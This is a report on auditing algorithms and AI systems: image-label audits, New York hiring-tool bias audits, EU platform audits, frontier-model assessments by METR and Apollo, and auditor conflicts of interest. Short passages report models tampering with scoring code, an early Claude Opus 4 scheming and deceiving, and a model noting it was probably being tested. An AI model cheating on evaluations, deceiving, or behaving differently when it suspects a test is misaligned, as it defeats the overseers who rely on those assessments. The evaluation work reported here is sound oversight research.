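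The samples can't show what share of all AI content on a platform carries a label. LinkedIn's 67% in March probably reflects the choice of generators. LinkedIn labelled everything from two of the three companies and nothing from the third, Meta, so with equal numbers from each it would score exactly two thirds. If Indicator had left out Meta's images, LinkedIn would have scored 100%. Instagram's 15 of 105 would normally suggest a true rate between about 9% and 22%, but that range applies only to images from the same tools, posted in the same way.

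This also makes the improvement since October harder to interpret. The October sample included videos from TikTok's own tool, while the March sample came only from Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the different mix of sources may explain some of the change. Part of the improvement is probably real, since Indicator found that Google had begun to add C2PA metadata more consistently.

AI Forensics instead looked at posts already appearing in search results. Only about half of the TikTok posts with AI imagery had a label, and only 23% of those on Instagram. A sample like this is closer to what users see, but the researchers had to decide for themselves which posts were AI-made, and would have missed the most convincing fakes. The Instagram figure is also based on just 13 posts, three of which were labelled. An auditor could use both methods, with self-made images to find where the labelling process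 fails and real posts to estimate how much those failures matter.

In August, Indicator wrote that the seven missing detectors appeared to breach current law. That is more plausible for California than for the EU. The EU marking duty had not yet begun for generators already on the European market, and the code lets a signatory publish a specification that others can use to build a detector instead of offering its own. In California, the September amendment lets providers rely on a suitable third-party tool. An auditor who repeated the census today would need to check for these alternatives before reporting a breach.

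Catching every image is a demanding standard, because a tool fails it with a single miss. Only one detector met it, but its perfect score is weak evidence that it is flawless. If the researchers divided the 243 tests evenly, each tool faced about 40, and a perfect score on 40 images is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 7%.

Lack of access is the main limit on all three audits. Indicator could see from outside that a picture had no label, but often couldn't tell whether the platform had lost the mark, ignored it, or read it and decided not to show it. A hired auditor with access to the platform's records could follow the same 105 images through the upload process and find the step that failed. The code will help outsiders a little by requiring signatories to give independent researchers and journalists free, unlimited access to their detectors. Anyone who checks a piece of content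 can also ask for a signed result with a timestamp and a hash of the content, which gives auditors evidence that a provider can't easily dispute later.

### Why a missing mark doesn't show that a person made something

If a provider's detector finds nothing, the content may still come from AI. It may have been made by another company's generator or by one that adds no marks. It may predate the marking duty, which doesn't require anyone to mark old content. A text may be too short to carry a detectable mark, the mark may not have survived handling, or the detector may have missed it. Southern (2026), in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*, makes the same point about Claude's text.

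A calculation shows how little a negative result can tell anyone. Suppose an editor thinks there is an even chance that a picture is AI-made. The detector catches 95% of marked images with 1% false alarms, but only half of all AI images carry a mark it can read. It therefore catches 47.5% of AI images overall. If it finds nothing, the chance that the picture is AI-made falls from 50% to about 35%:

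0.525 ÷ (0.525 + 0.99) ≈ 0.35

Here 0.525 is the share of AI images that the detector misses, and 0.99 is the share of other images that it correctly passes. Even if the detector caught every marked image, an image it passed would still have a one in three chance of being AI-generated, because the detector would miss the half of AI images that are unmarked.

Forensic detectors could help in principle because they don't depend on marks. They look instead for traces that generators leave unintentionally. The code makes them optional on the grounds that they were not mature enough, and it lets signatories restrict the results to verified experts.

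Signatories can also restrict access to their detectors for plain-text watermarks, since unreliable results could mislead the public. The restriction protects people from false accusations, but it leaves most readers with no way to check a text. On the day the last EU marking deadline passed, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were still struggling to let people check whether their tools had generated a text. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI, told Byrne that the lack of effective public tools was disappointing.

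A mark can also mislead when AI contributed little to the text. Stan (2026) reports in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark appears even in text the model has only proofread. A student who wrote an essay and asked Claude only to correct the spelling could therefore get a positive result. California's law partly addresses this problem for images, since its verification tools now disregard minor changes such as cropping and colour correction. However, a newspaper can publish an entirely AI-written article without a visible label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

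An auditor of the bank's picture should therefore report exactly which marks they tested for and which they found. The auditor could sign a statement that "we found no mark from the six providers whose detectors we used", but would need other evidence to conclude that "this photograph is authentic", such as the original camera file or a witness who saw the queue.

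## What existing algorithm audits did and found

Outside bodies have been auditing algorithms for several years. New York City requires yearly audits of hiring tools, and the EU requires them for the largest online platforms. Two hiring-software companies have paid for audits that the law did not require, and developers of frontier models have let METR and Apollo Research test their systems. Most of this work was not about logs, explanations or labels, but it is the best record of what outsiders learn when a company gives them access.

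### New York's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, an employer in New York City may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer hires the auditor and must publish a summary of the results on its website. This rule, Local Law 144, was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

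The auditor has to calculate one main statistic, the impact ratio, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool screens applicants for a call centre and advances 160 of 400 men (40%) and 99 of 300 women (33%). The women's impact ratio is 0.33 ÷ 0.40, or 0.825. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching that law, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

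If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that the required measures do not reflect how employers use the tools. If half of 500 men and half of 500 women score above the median, both groups have a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 50 scorers and 40 of them are men, women are interviewed at a quarter of the men's rate, a ratio of 0.25.

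Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors have direct access to the vendor's software and training data. An auditor can do the required calculations from a spreadsheet of applicants and outcomes without seeing the model.

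#### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to candidates that the law requires. Only 11 employers had published both.

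The 373 employers without an audit report did not necessarily break the law. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets one of these conditions, so two employers could lease the same software and only one would have to audit it. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was never subject to it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for other employers, such as warehouses.

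Some evidence suggests that employers hold back bad results. In a companion study, several auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. This can be rational, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants sue for more.

#### What the published audits contain

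Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios among 386. The two results differ less than they appear to, because a single low ratio puts an audit in the 53%, and reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios on average.

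The more serious trouble is missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and the auditor doesn't know the group of another *x* applicants, the group's true selection rate lies between

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

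Suppose 60 of the call centre's applicants didn't give their sex. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 99 ÷ 360, or 27.5%, and their impact ratio 0.69. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.10. Both extremes are unlikely, but just 10 rejected women among the 60 would push the ratio below 0.8. Using the same method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test might really have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the rest, the figure was 28%.

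Some audits provided little or no evidence about the tool as the employer used it. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. It also allows "test data" where real data is too scarce, and 16% of the reports used test data. In some of these, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results provide no information about the tool.

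The audits were also poor records. The law requires the date the employer first used the tool, but the researchers couldn't find it in 86% of cases. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether a change in a ratio between 2023 and 2024 was due to a change in the tool. Several employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, which erased the first year's results. One auditor awarded "passes" even to tools for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone.

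#### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. Both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, so neither could have caught an employer that had failed to commission a required one.

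The department relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's complaint hotline, three quarters of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply.

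Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. They report that the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including closer review of audits and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to find out why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

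The department may since have become more active. It has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced hiring discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

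### The EU's audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, covers far more than bias. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor judges the company against each of its duties under the Act and has the right to see all relevant data and premises. The company then publishes the auditor's report and its own response.

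EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, published in late 2024. The second round followed a year later, and KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two.

| Conclusions on individual duties | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

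Despite these figures, 19 of the 23 services in the second round received a negative overall opinion, apparently because failing a single duty is usually enough. Only Snapchat and the pornography site Stripchat had no negative conclusion on any duty and no negative overall opinion. X also had no negative conclusions, but its auditor still gave a negative overall opinion because the European Commission had so many investigations open. For Facebook and Instagram, the same circumstance led the auditor to give no overall opinion. Readers can't compare platforms by their overall opinions if auditors treat the same facts so differently.

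The improvement is also hard to interpret because platforms may have become better at complying, auditors may have become more lenient, and four of the services were new to the second round. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it was partly assessing its own work in this study.

#### Recommender systems, notices and disclosures

Of the duties covered by these audits, Article 27 of the DSA comes closest to requiring platforms to explain an algorithm. A platform must state in its terms and conditions the main parameters that determine what its recommender system shows people, and why some count for more than others. KPMG found no negative opinions on recommender systems in the second round of audits, a marked improvement, but judged that platforms still disclosed too little about how they weight the parameters.

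An auditor could reach a positive conclusion on Article 27 by confirming that the terms contain a list of parameters, or by changing those parameters in a test copy of the system and checking that the ranking responds as the terms imply. Only the second method would show that the explanation is true, and critics doubt that the first-round auditors used it. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025), from a research project at the University of Amsterdam, criticises auditors' reluctance to interpret the law or to examine risks in any depth, especially those from recommender systems. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied 19 of the audit reports and also found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency.

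Auditors were tougher on some narrower duties. When someone reports illegal content, Article 16(5) requires the platform to tell them promptly what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of audit reports had a negative conclusion on this duty and another 19% had a positive one with comments. This duty is much easier to test than Article 27, since an auditor can sample user notices and check whether and when each person got an answer.

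Even when a duty is narrow, auditors may not test it rigorously. Article 26(2) requires platforms to let users declare that a post is advertising, so that others can recognise it. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors assessed this duty on eight platforms popular with influencers. The auditors understood the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour, but found all eight platforms compliant. An auditor who checks only that a declaration button exists can't tell whether influencers use it.

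#### X changes its auditor

The vaguest duties require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as those to elections and public health. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) finds that first-round auditors mostly dealt with the vagueness by checking procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a remedy. The auditors gave mainly positive conclusions and tended to recommend clearer policies and more documentation.

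FTI Consulting, which audited X, was the exception. It reached negative conclusions on systemic risk, partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising contributed to the risks. FTI also couldn't confirm that X had kept the supporting documents for its risk assessment, as the Act requires, so it gave no conclusion on that duty. X said it had assessed the risks of its data practices separately but didn't produce the assessment.

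X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might take a different view. It then hired BDO for the second round. BDO followed guidance from an industry group of large audit firms, under which auditors should often withhold a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. Four other platforms had received no conclusion on systemic risk in the first round for the same reason. The firms argue that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear being sued if the Commission later contradicts them, and objects that the practice removes the auditor where scrutiny matters most.

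Albert also complains that auditors' methods and evidence were hard to discern in the first round. They were somewhat clearer in the second, but this varied between reports. X's report (2025) has an appendix that lists the specific tests, when they were done and their results, while KPMG found that other reports didn't consistently state how the auditor had tested each duty.

Audit results are also old by the time they are published. EY's second audits of Google's services covered June 2024 to May 2025 and finished on 27 August 2025 (Google, 2025). The second-round reports came out in late November and early December (Compact, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, 2026), when evidence from the start of the audit period was about 18 months old.

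KPMG credits platforms with adding points of contact and support for more languages, often midway through the audited year, but it saw limited evidence of lasting repairs to the notices about reported content. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. It based the fine on its own investigation, and it is unclear how much the audits contributed.

### Two audits that companies volunteered for

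A vendor of hiring software can also commission an audit voluntarily. In the best-known example, pymetrics, which assessed job applicants with short computer games, paid a team at Northeastern University roughly $100,000 to audit its software in 2020.

The researchers signed a confidentiality agreement and received source code, documentation and data from pymetrics, which is far more than an auditor needs under Local Law 144. They tested the company's claim that it checked every model against the four-fifths rule before a client used it, and fixed or discarded those that failed. The software passed the team's tests of whether the code performed this check correctly, whether the models used applicants' race or sex as an input, and whether an employee could bypass the safeguards by mistake or on purpose.

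The results appeared in 2021 as a conference paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Christo Wilson and seven co-authors. Four of the eight worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli. Joint authorship makes it harder to tell the auditor's judgement from the company's account of itself. But the paper describes the questions and methods in enough detail for others to criticise them, which few of the New York reports do. The audit's main limit is that the team didn't examine whether the games predict who will do a job well, so a tool that doesn't predict this could pass the audit and still be used to reject applicants.

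An audit of HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, led to a dispute over the audit's scope and publicity. HireVue hired the algorithm auditor ORCAA to examine one product, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. ORCAA relied mainly on documents and interviews with people whom the software might affect, not on its own tests of the model. In January 2021, HireVue announced that the audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias.

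Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, objected that HireVue's announcement overstated a narrow review. Anyone who wanted to read ORCAA's report had to request it from HireVue and accept restrictions on sharing it, so most people saw only the company's version. HireVue also said in the announcement that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. It had begun to drop the facial analysis before the audit came out, but readers could easily have thought that ORCAA had examined it or caused its removal.

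A company may have good reasons for a narrow audit, since it costs less and can still be useful. But it becomes a problem when the company then controls both the announcement and the report. Different employers may also publish the same narrow results. Gerchick and colleagues later found what seemed to be the same audit results for HireVue tools on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. New York's rules on pooled data could allow this, but an applicant to Pfizer might reasonably assume that the figures describe Pfizer's own hiring.

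### METR and Apollo Research

Frontier model developers usually call outside work on their systems an "assessment". The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between confirming a developer's own tests, testing its safety claims by independent methods, and supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Only the first two check the developer's claims. Developers choose the timing and depth of assessments based on what they think will be most informative, and the forum concedes that the results are hard to compare without technical standards.

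METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it depends on them for access. In April 2025 it reported on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini after about three weeks with early versions. It called its findings preliminary, citing the short time and limited information. It still detected cheating in 1% to 2% of o3's attempts at tasks, including tampering with the code that scored the model's work.

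OpenAI gave METR more information for its August 2025 report on GPT-5. METR could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had trained and tested the model. This let METR draw a firmer conclusion, that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause the catastrophic harms METR had looked for. But the conclusion rested partly on answers that METR couldn't check. In return for the confidential information, METR had to get approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing the report. METR disclosed this condition and said it didn't apply to its other published reports. Readers therefore know that OpenAI could have asked for changes, but they don't know whether it did.

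METR has also done what the forum calls a holistic review, examining a developer's reasoning instead of running its own tests. In October 2025, Anthropic published its assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage its work, together with METR's review. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with some of the arguments. The August 2026 agreement, under which METR examines Anthropic's records of its models' break-ins, goes further by letting METR look for evidence beyond what the company chose to write up.

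Apollo's findings have mostly appeared in developers' publications. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had tested an early version, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing it, even internally. Anthropic said it had since largely fixed the problem. The episode is good evidence that an outside assessor's negative findings can be published, but weaker evidence about the model customers got, because Apollo's finding concerned the earlier version.

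Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 because it had too little time. It received a first version of the model on 24 January, and Anthropic released the model without a formal assessment from Apollo on 5 February. Apollo saw no serious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model's output so often included remarks that this was probably a test that Apollo didn't think the results meant much. Better experiments would have taken too long. An auditor in the same position would issue a disclaimer of opinion, and Apollo's refusal was more useful to readers than a weak finding of "no evidence of scheming" would have been.

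Brundage and colleagues, who include METR and Apollo staff, say current practice in AI reaches at most the lowest of their four assurance levels. The cases from 2025 mostly fit that description. METR's access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff in 2026 probably comes closer to the second level, but only for one set of incidents, not the whole company.

### How far the audits reached logs, explanations and labels

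| Audits | Logs and records | Explanations | Labels and notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employers' hiring data was the raw material; the law doesn't make auditors test whether it is complete | Not covered; the results describe groups, not individuals | Employers must notify candidates, but the bias audit doesn't cover the notice |
| Digital Services Act | Some checks of retained documents | Recommender parameters | Advertising disclosures; replies to people who report content |
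| pymetrics and HireVue | Not the subject | Not the subject | Not the subject |
| METR and Apollo | METR examines transcripts of Anthropic's incidents | Assessors read models' reasoning as evidence of behaviour | Not the subject |

Only the DSA audits touch on logging, explanation and labelling together. On explanation, they examine a platform's general account of its recommender system, not the reason for one person's result. For the bank's applicant, the equivalent would be a page on the bank's website listing the scoring model's inputs.

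New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to tell candidates at least ten business days in advance which qualifications and characteristics an automated hiring tool will assess. Employers must also disclose, either on their website or on request, what data they collect, where it comes from and how long they keep it. An auditor could check these claims against the tool's settings and the employer's database, often in a day or two, but the law does not require this. Only three of the notices that Wright and colleagues collected mentioned the types of data.

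## How payment and selection affect what auditors report

New York employers hire the firms that audit their recruitment tools, large platforms pay for their own audits under the Digital Services Act, and the bank would choose and pay whoever checks its loan system. The bank's auditor would therefore have a conflict of interest, because wanting to keep a paying client could bias its judgement. An auditor in this position may still report honestly, but someone who reads a favourable report can't tell how much the fee influenced it.

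### Where the pressure comes from

Paying an auditor only for a good result would be plainly corrupt, and few would agree to it. Brundage and colleagues point out that a fixed fee doesn't solve the problem, since the auditor may still expect future work to depend on this year's findings. That expectation can influence the report even if the client makes no threat. X replaced its auditor after a critical first report. Nobody has shown that the criticism was the reason, but other audit firms will have noticed the replacement.

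The pressure grows with the client's share of the auditor's income. In other fields, a client usually counts as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor with equal-sized clients needs at least seven to keep each one below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each one below 10%. There are few frontier AI developers, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher threshold may be necessary, or that auditors take on other kinds of work.

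An auditor's other work for a client can also create a conflict of interest. Desai gives the example of a firm that evaluates safety controls it helped to design. If the bank pays a firm €300,000 to build its logging system and €50,000 to audit it, a bad finding would embarrass the firm and endanger the larger contract.

An auditor that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. Developers of frontier models take part in evaluations voluntarily, and an assessor that embarrasses one of them may not get early access to its next model. Individual auditors who hope to work for a developer also have a reason to be agreeable. Many AI experts own shares in the companies they would examine, and former employees of private companies may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding shares in the companies they audit and requiring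 everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

Much of auditors' bias towards their clients can arise without anyone deciding to lie. Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles, who study auditors of carbon offsets, blame "economic incentives and an unconscious bias" for findings that favour the client, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025).

### A model of the auditor's choice

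Suppose the auditor finds that the bank's log is missing 8% of decisions, when the agreed limit is 5%. The auditor can report this or pass the log anyway.

The auditor profits €40,000 a year from the bank and hopes to keep it as a client for five more years, for a total of €200,000. A harsh report would raise the chance of losing the bank by 50 percentage points, so it would cost the auditor €100,000 on average. A false report has a 2% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor €1 million in penalties and lost business, so it would cost €20,000 on average. The auditor is therefore €80,000 better off, on average, with the false report.

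In general, a false report pays if

r × m × T > q × C

where r is the increase in the chance of losing the client after a harsh report, m is the yearly profit from the client, T is the number of years at stake, q is the chance of exposure and C is its cost.

| Situation | Average cost of a harsh report | Average cost of a false report | Which pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | €100,000 | €20,000 | False |
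| Exposure costs €3 million | €100,000 | €60,000 | False |
| A central pool pays the fee, but the bank still picks the auditor | €100,000 | €20,000 | False |
| The auditor must leave after one more year | €20,000 | €20,000 | Neither |
| An outside body assigns the auditor for all five years | €0 | €20,000 | Honest |
| Repeat checks raise the chance of exposure to 20% | €100,000 | €200,000 | Honest |
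| The same repeat checks, but the bank also buys consulting worth €60,000 a year in profit | €250,000 | €200,000 | False |

Heavier penalties are a weak remedy if exposure is rare. At a 2% chance of exposure, the cost would have to exceed €5 million to make honest reporting more profitable, and a small audit firm would go bankrupt long before paying that much. Raising the chance above 10% would also make honest reporting more profitable, without changing the penalty.

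When an outside body assigns auditors, they no longer fear losing the client. But with assignment alone, an auditor earns only €20,000 more by reporting honestly than dishonestly, so a secret payment of €25,000 would make dishonesty more profitable. With repeat checks as well, the bank would have to offer more than €200,000.

The model leaves out professional pride, which favours honesty. It also leaves out the money an auditor saves by skipping the work and the new clients that a reputation for leniency may attract, both of which favour a false report. The model assumes that a false report can be proved false, but if the finding is a matter of judgement, such as whether an explanation is "meaningful", the chance of exposure may be close to zero.

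### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of these ideas is a two-year experiment involving factories and the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases. On paper, the safeguards were reasonable. An audit team could examine at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

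Among plants that reported a payment, the average was about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

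- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

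Near the end of the second year, engineers also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the engineers found only 56% within it. The difference, 29% of all readings, is the paper's measure of false compliance. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

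Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported compliance much less often at plants where it had been assigned by lot, so the drop was not due to better auditors joining.

In a survey about six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) The fall came from water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. It was concentrated among the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It often cut off power or threatened closure at plants more than ten times over the limit, but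 rarely at those slightly over it.

The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group affect the estimate, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. That figure is easier to understand, but it is not the one in the paper.

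The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They expected some parts to fail on their own. A central fund would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and higher pay without checks would probably raise auditors' incomes without improving their reports.

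They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 the state extended random assignment to all plants that need an audit. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price. The experiment lasted only two years, though, and the people doing the repeat checks could eventually collude with the auditors.

### How far it carries over to AI

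The design depends on a second reading to show whether the first was right. This is even easier for the bank's log than for a chimney, because gas that left the chimney ten days ago is gone, while a second auditor can match the same letters to the same log entries and should get the same count. If an outside service has time-stamped the log, the bank can't have repaired it between the two audits. Labels are also fairly easy to recheck, though a platform may have changed its software since the first audit.

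Explanations are harder to check, because two honest auditors who choose different reference applicants can disagree about the main reason for the same score. A repeat check is fair only if the method was agreed beforehand and the bank has kept the model that produced the score.

The hardest judgement to check is that a frontier model is unlikely to do something terrible. There is no known correct answer to compare with the auditor's, and the event may never happen even if the judgement was careless. A second team could repeat the tests, but if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, both teams will get the same wrong answer. An accuracy bonus would then reward auditors for agreeing with each other. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which would reveal careless work but not mistakes that the auditors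 share.

Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, all measuring the same pollutants by standard methods. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist evaluators of frontier AI, including government institutes, had only a few hundred full-time staff in total in January 2026. If only two teams are competent to test a model for help with biological weapons, choosing between them at random adds little independence.

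Finally, the plants cleaned up because they feared the regulator, which had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. New York has enforced its hiring law far more weakly, so more accurate bias audits there might not have changed what employers did.

### Evidence from finance and carbon offsets

Studies of financial auditors suggest that audit firms lose business when they report problems at their clients. In the United States, auditors of many public companies must issue an adverse opinion if they find a serious weakness in a company's controls over its financial reporting. Colorado State University's *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests* summarises a study of these opinions by Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe. Adverse opinions were linked to 2.8% lower growth in an audit firm's client list and 4.2% lower fees. The link was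 stronger if the criticised client was well known, and firms recovered some of the lost growth when they issued fewer adverse opinions.

These are correlations, and stricter firms may differ in other ways. About 5% of companies change auditor each year. At that rate, the average client stays for about 20 years, so keeping each one is worth a lot to the auditor, even though the risk of losing it in any given year is low.

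Reporting problems can also hurt the career of the partner who leads a client's audit. *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners* (Bakke and Rowe, 2026) reports that partners who issued adverse opinions were more likely to be moved to other clients and tended to end up with lower fees and less prestigious work. The effect was stronger for important clients and outside the four largest firms. Thomson Reuters' *Study finds negative impact on audit partners who give adverse internal control* adds that it was greatest when the opinion was likely to be more subjective. This is a bad sign for AI audits, which often require judging whether a measure is adequate. A payment reform that protects the firm's income may not help if the firm still punishes the partner.

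Public inspection of auditors helps but may not fully offset these incentives. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* notes that auditors may not make the improvements inspectors want if clients won't pay for them.

Credit ratings allow a more direct comparison, because some agencies charge the company they rate and others charge investors. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by one agency of each kind. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. This pattern is what one would expect if fees influenced ratings, though it doesn't prove which rating was right in each case.

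The carbon market is a recent example of the same arrangement. Companies buy offsets to compensate for their emissions, and the developers of offset projects pay auditors to confirm the climate benefit. *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (Transparency International U.S., 2025) cites Coglianese and Giles's study of 95 projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits significantly. At least one of these 95 projects had been validated by 64% of the auditors that were approved by Verra, the largest registry, and still active in December 2024.

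The 64% figure sounds worse than it is, because it doesn't measure how often auditors get it wrong. Verra replies in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers chose the 95 projects, out of 2,485 registered, because they knew these were bad. The 95 are 3.8% of the total, so an auditor that validated 30 projects picked at random would have about a 69% chance of including at least one. The figure still shows that the failures weren't confined to a few rogue firms. Giles told Mongabay (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025) that it is "potentially fatal" for an auditor to reject a project.

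### What rotation costs

Making companies change auditor every few years may not be enough to prevent lenient reporting. It leaves the auditor with less future income to protect, and a successor may find whatever the previous auditor missed. In the model, though, the incentive to be lenient disappears only near the end of the term, and a firm that moves from client to client still benefits from being known as lenient. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reports.

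Italy has required companies to rotate audit firms since 1975. In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015) found that outgoing auditors didn't reduce their effort in their final year but charged 7% more than usual. Incoming auditors worked 17% more hours than usual in their first year and charged 16% less, then more than recovered the discount through higher fees. The quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later in an auditor's term. Cameran and colleagues conclude that the Italian evidence doesn't support mandatory rotation.

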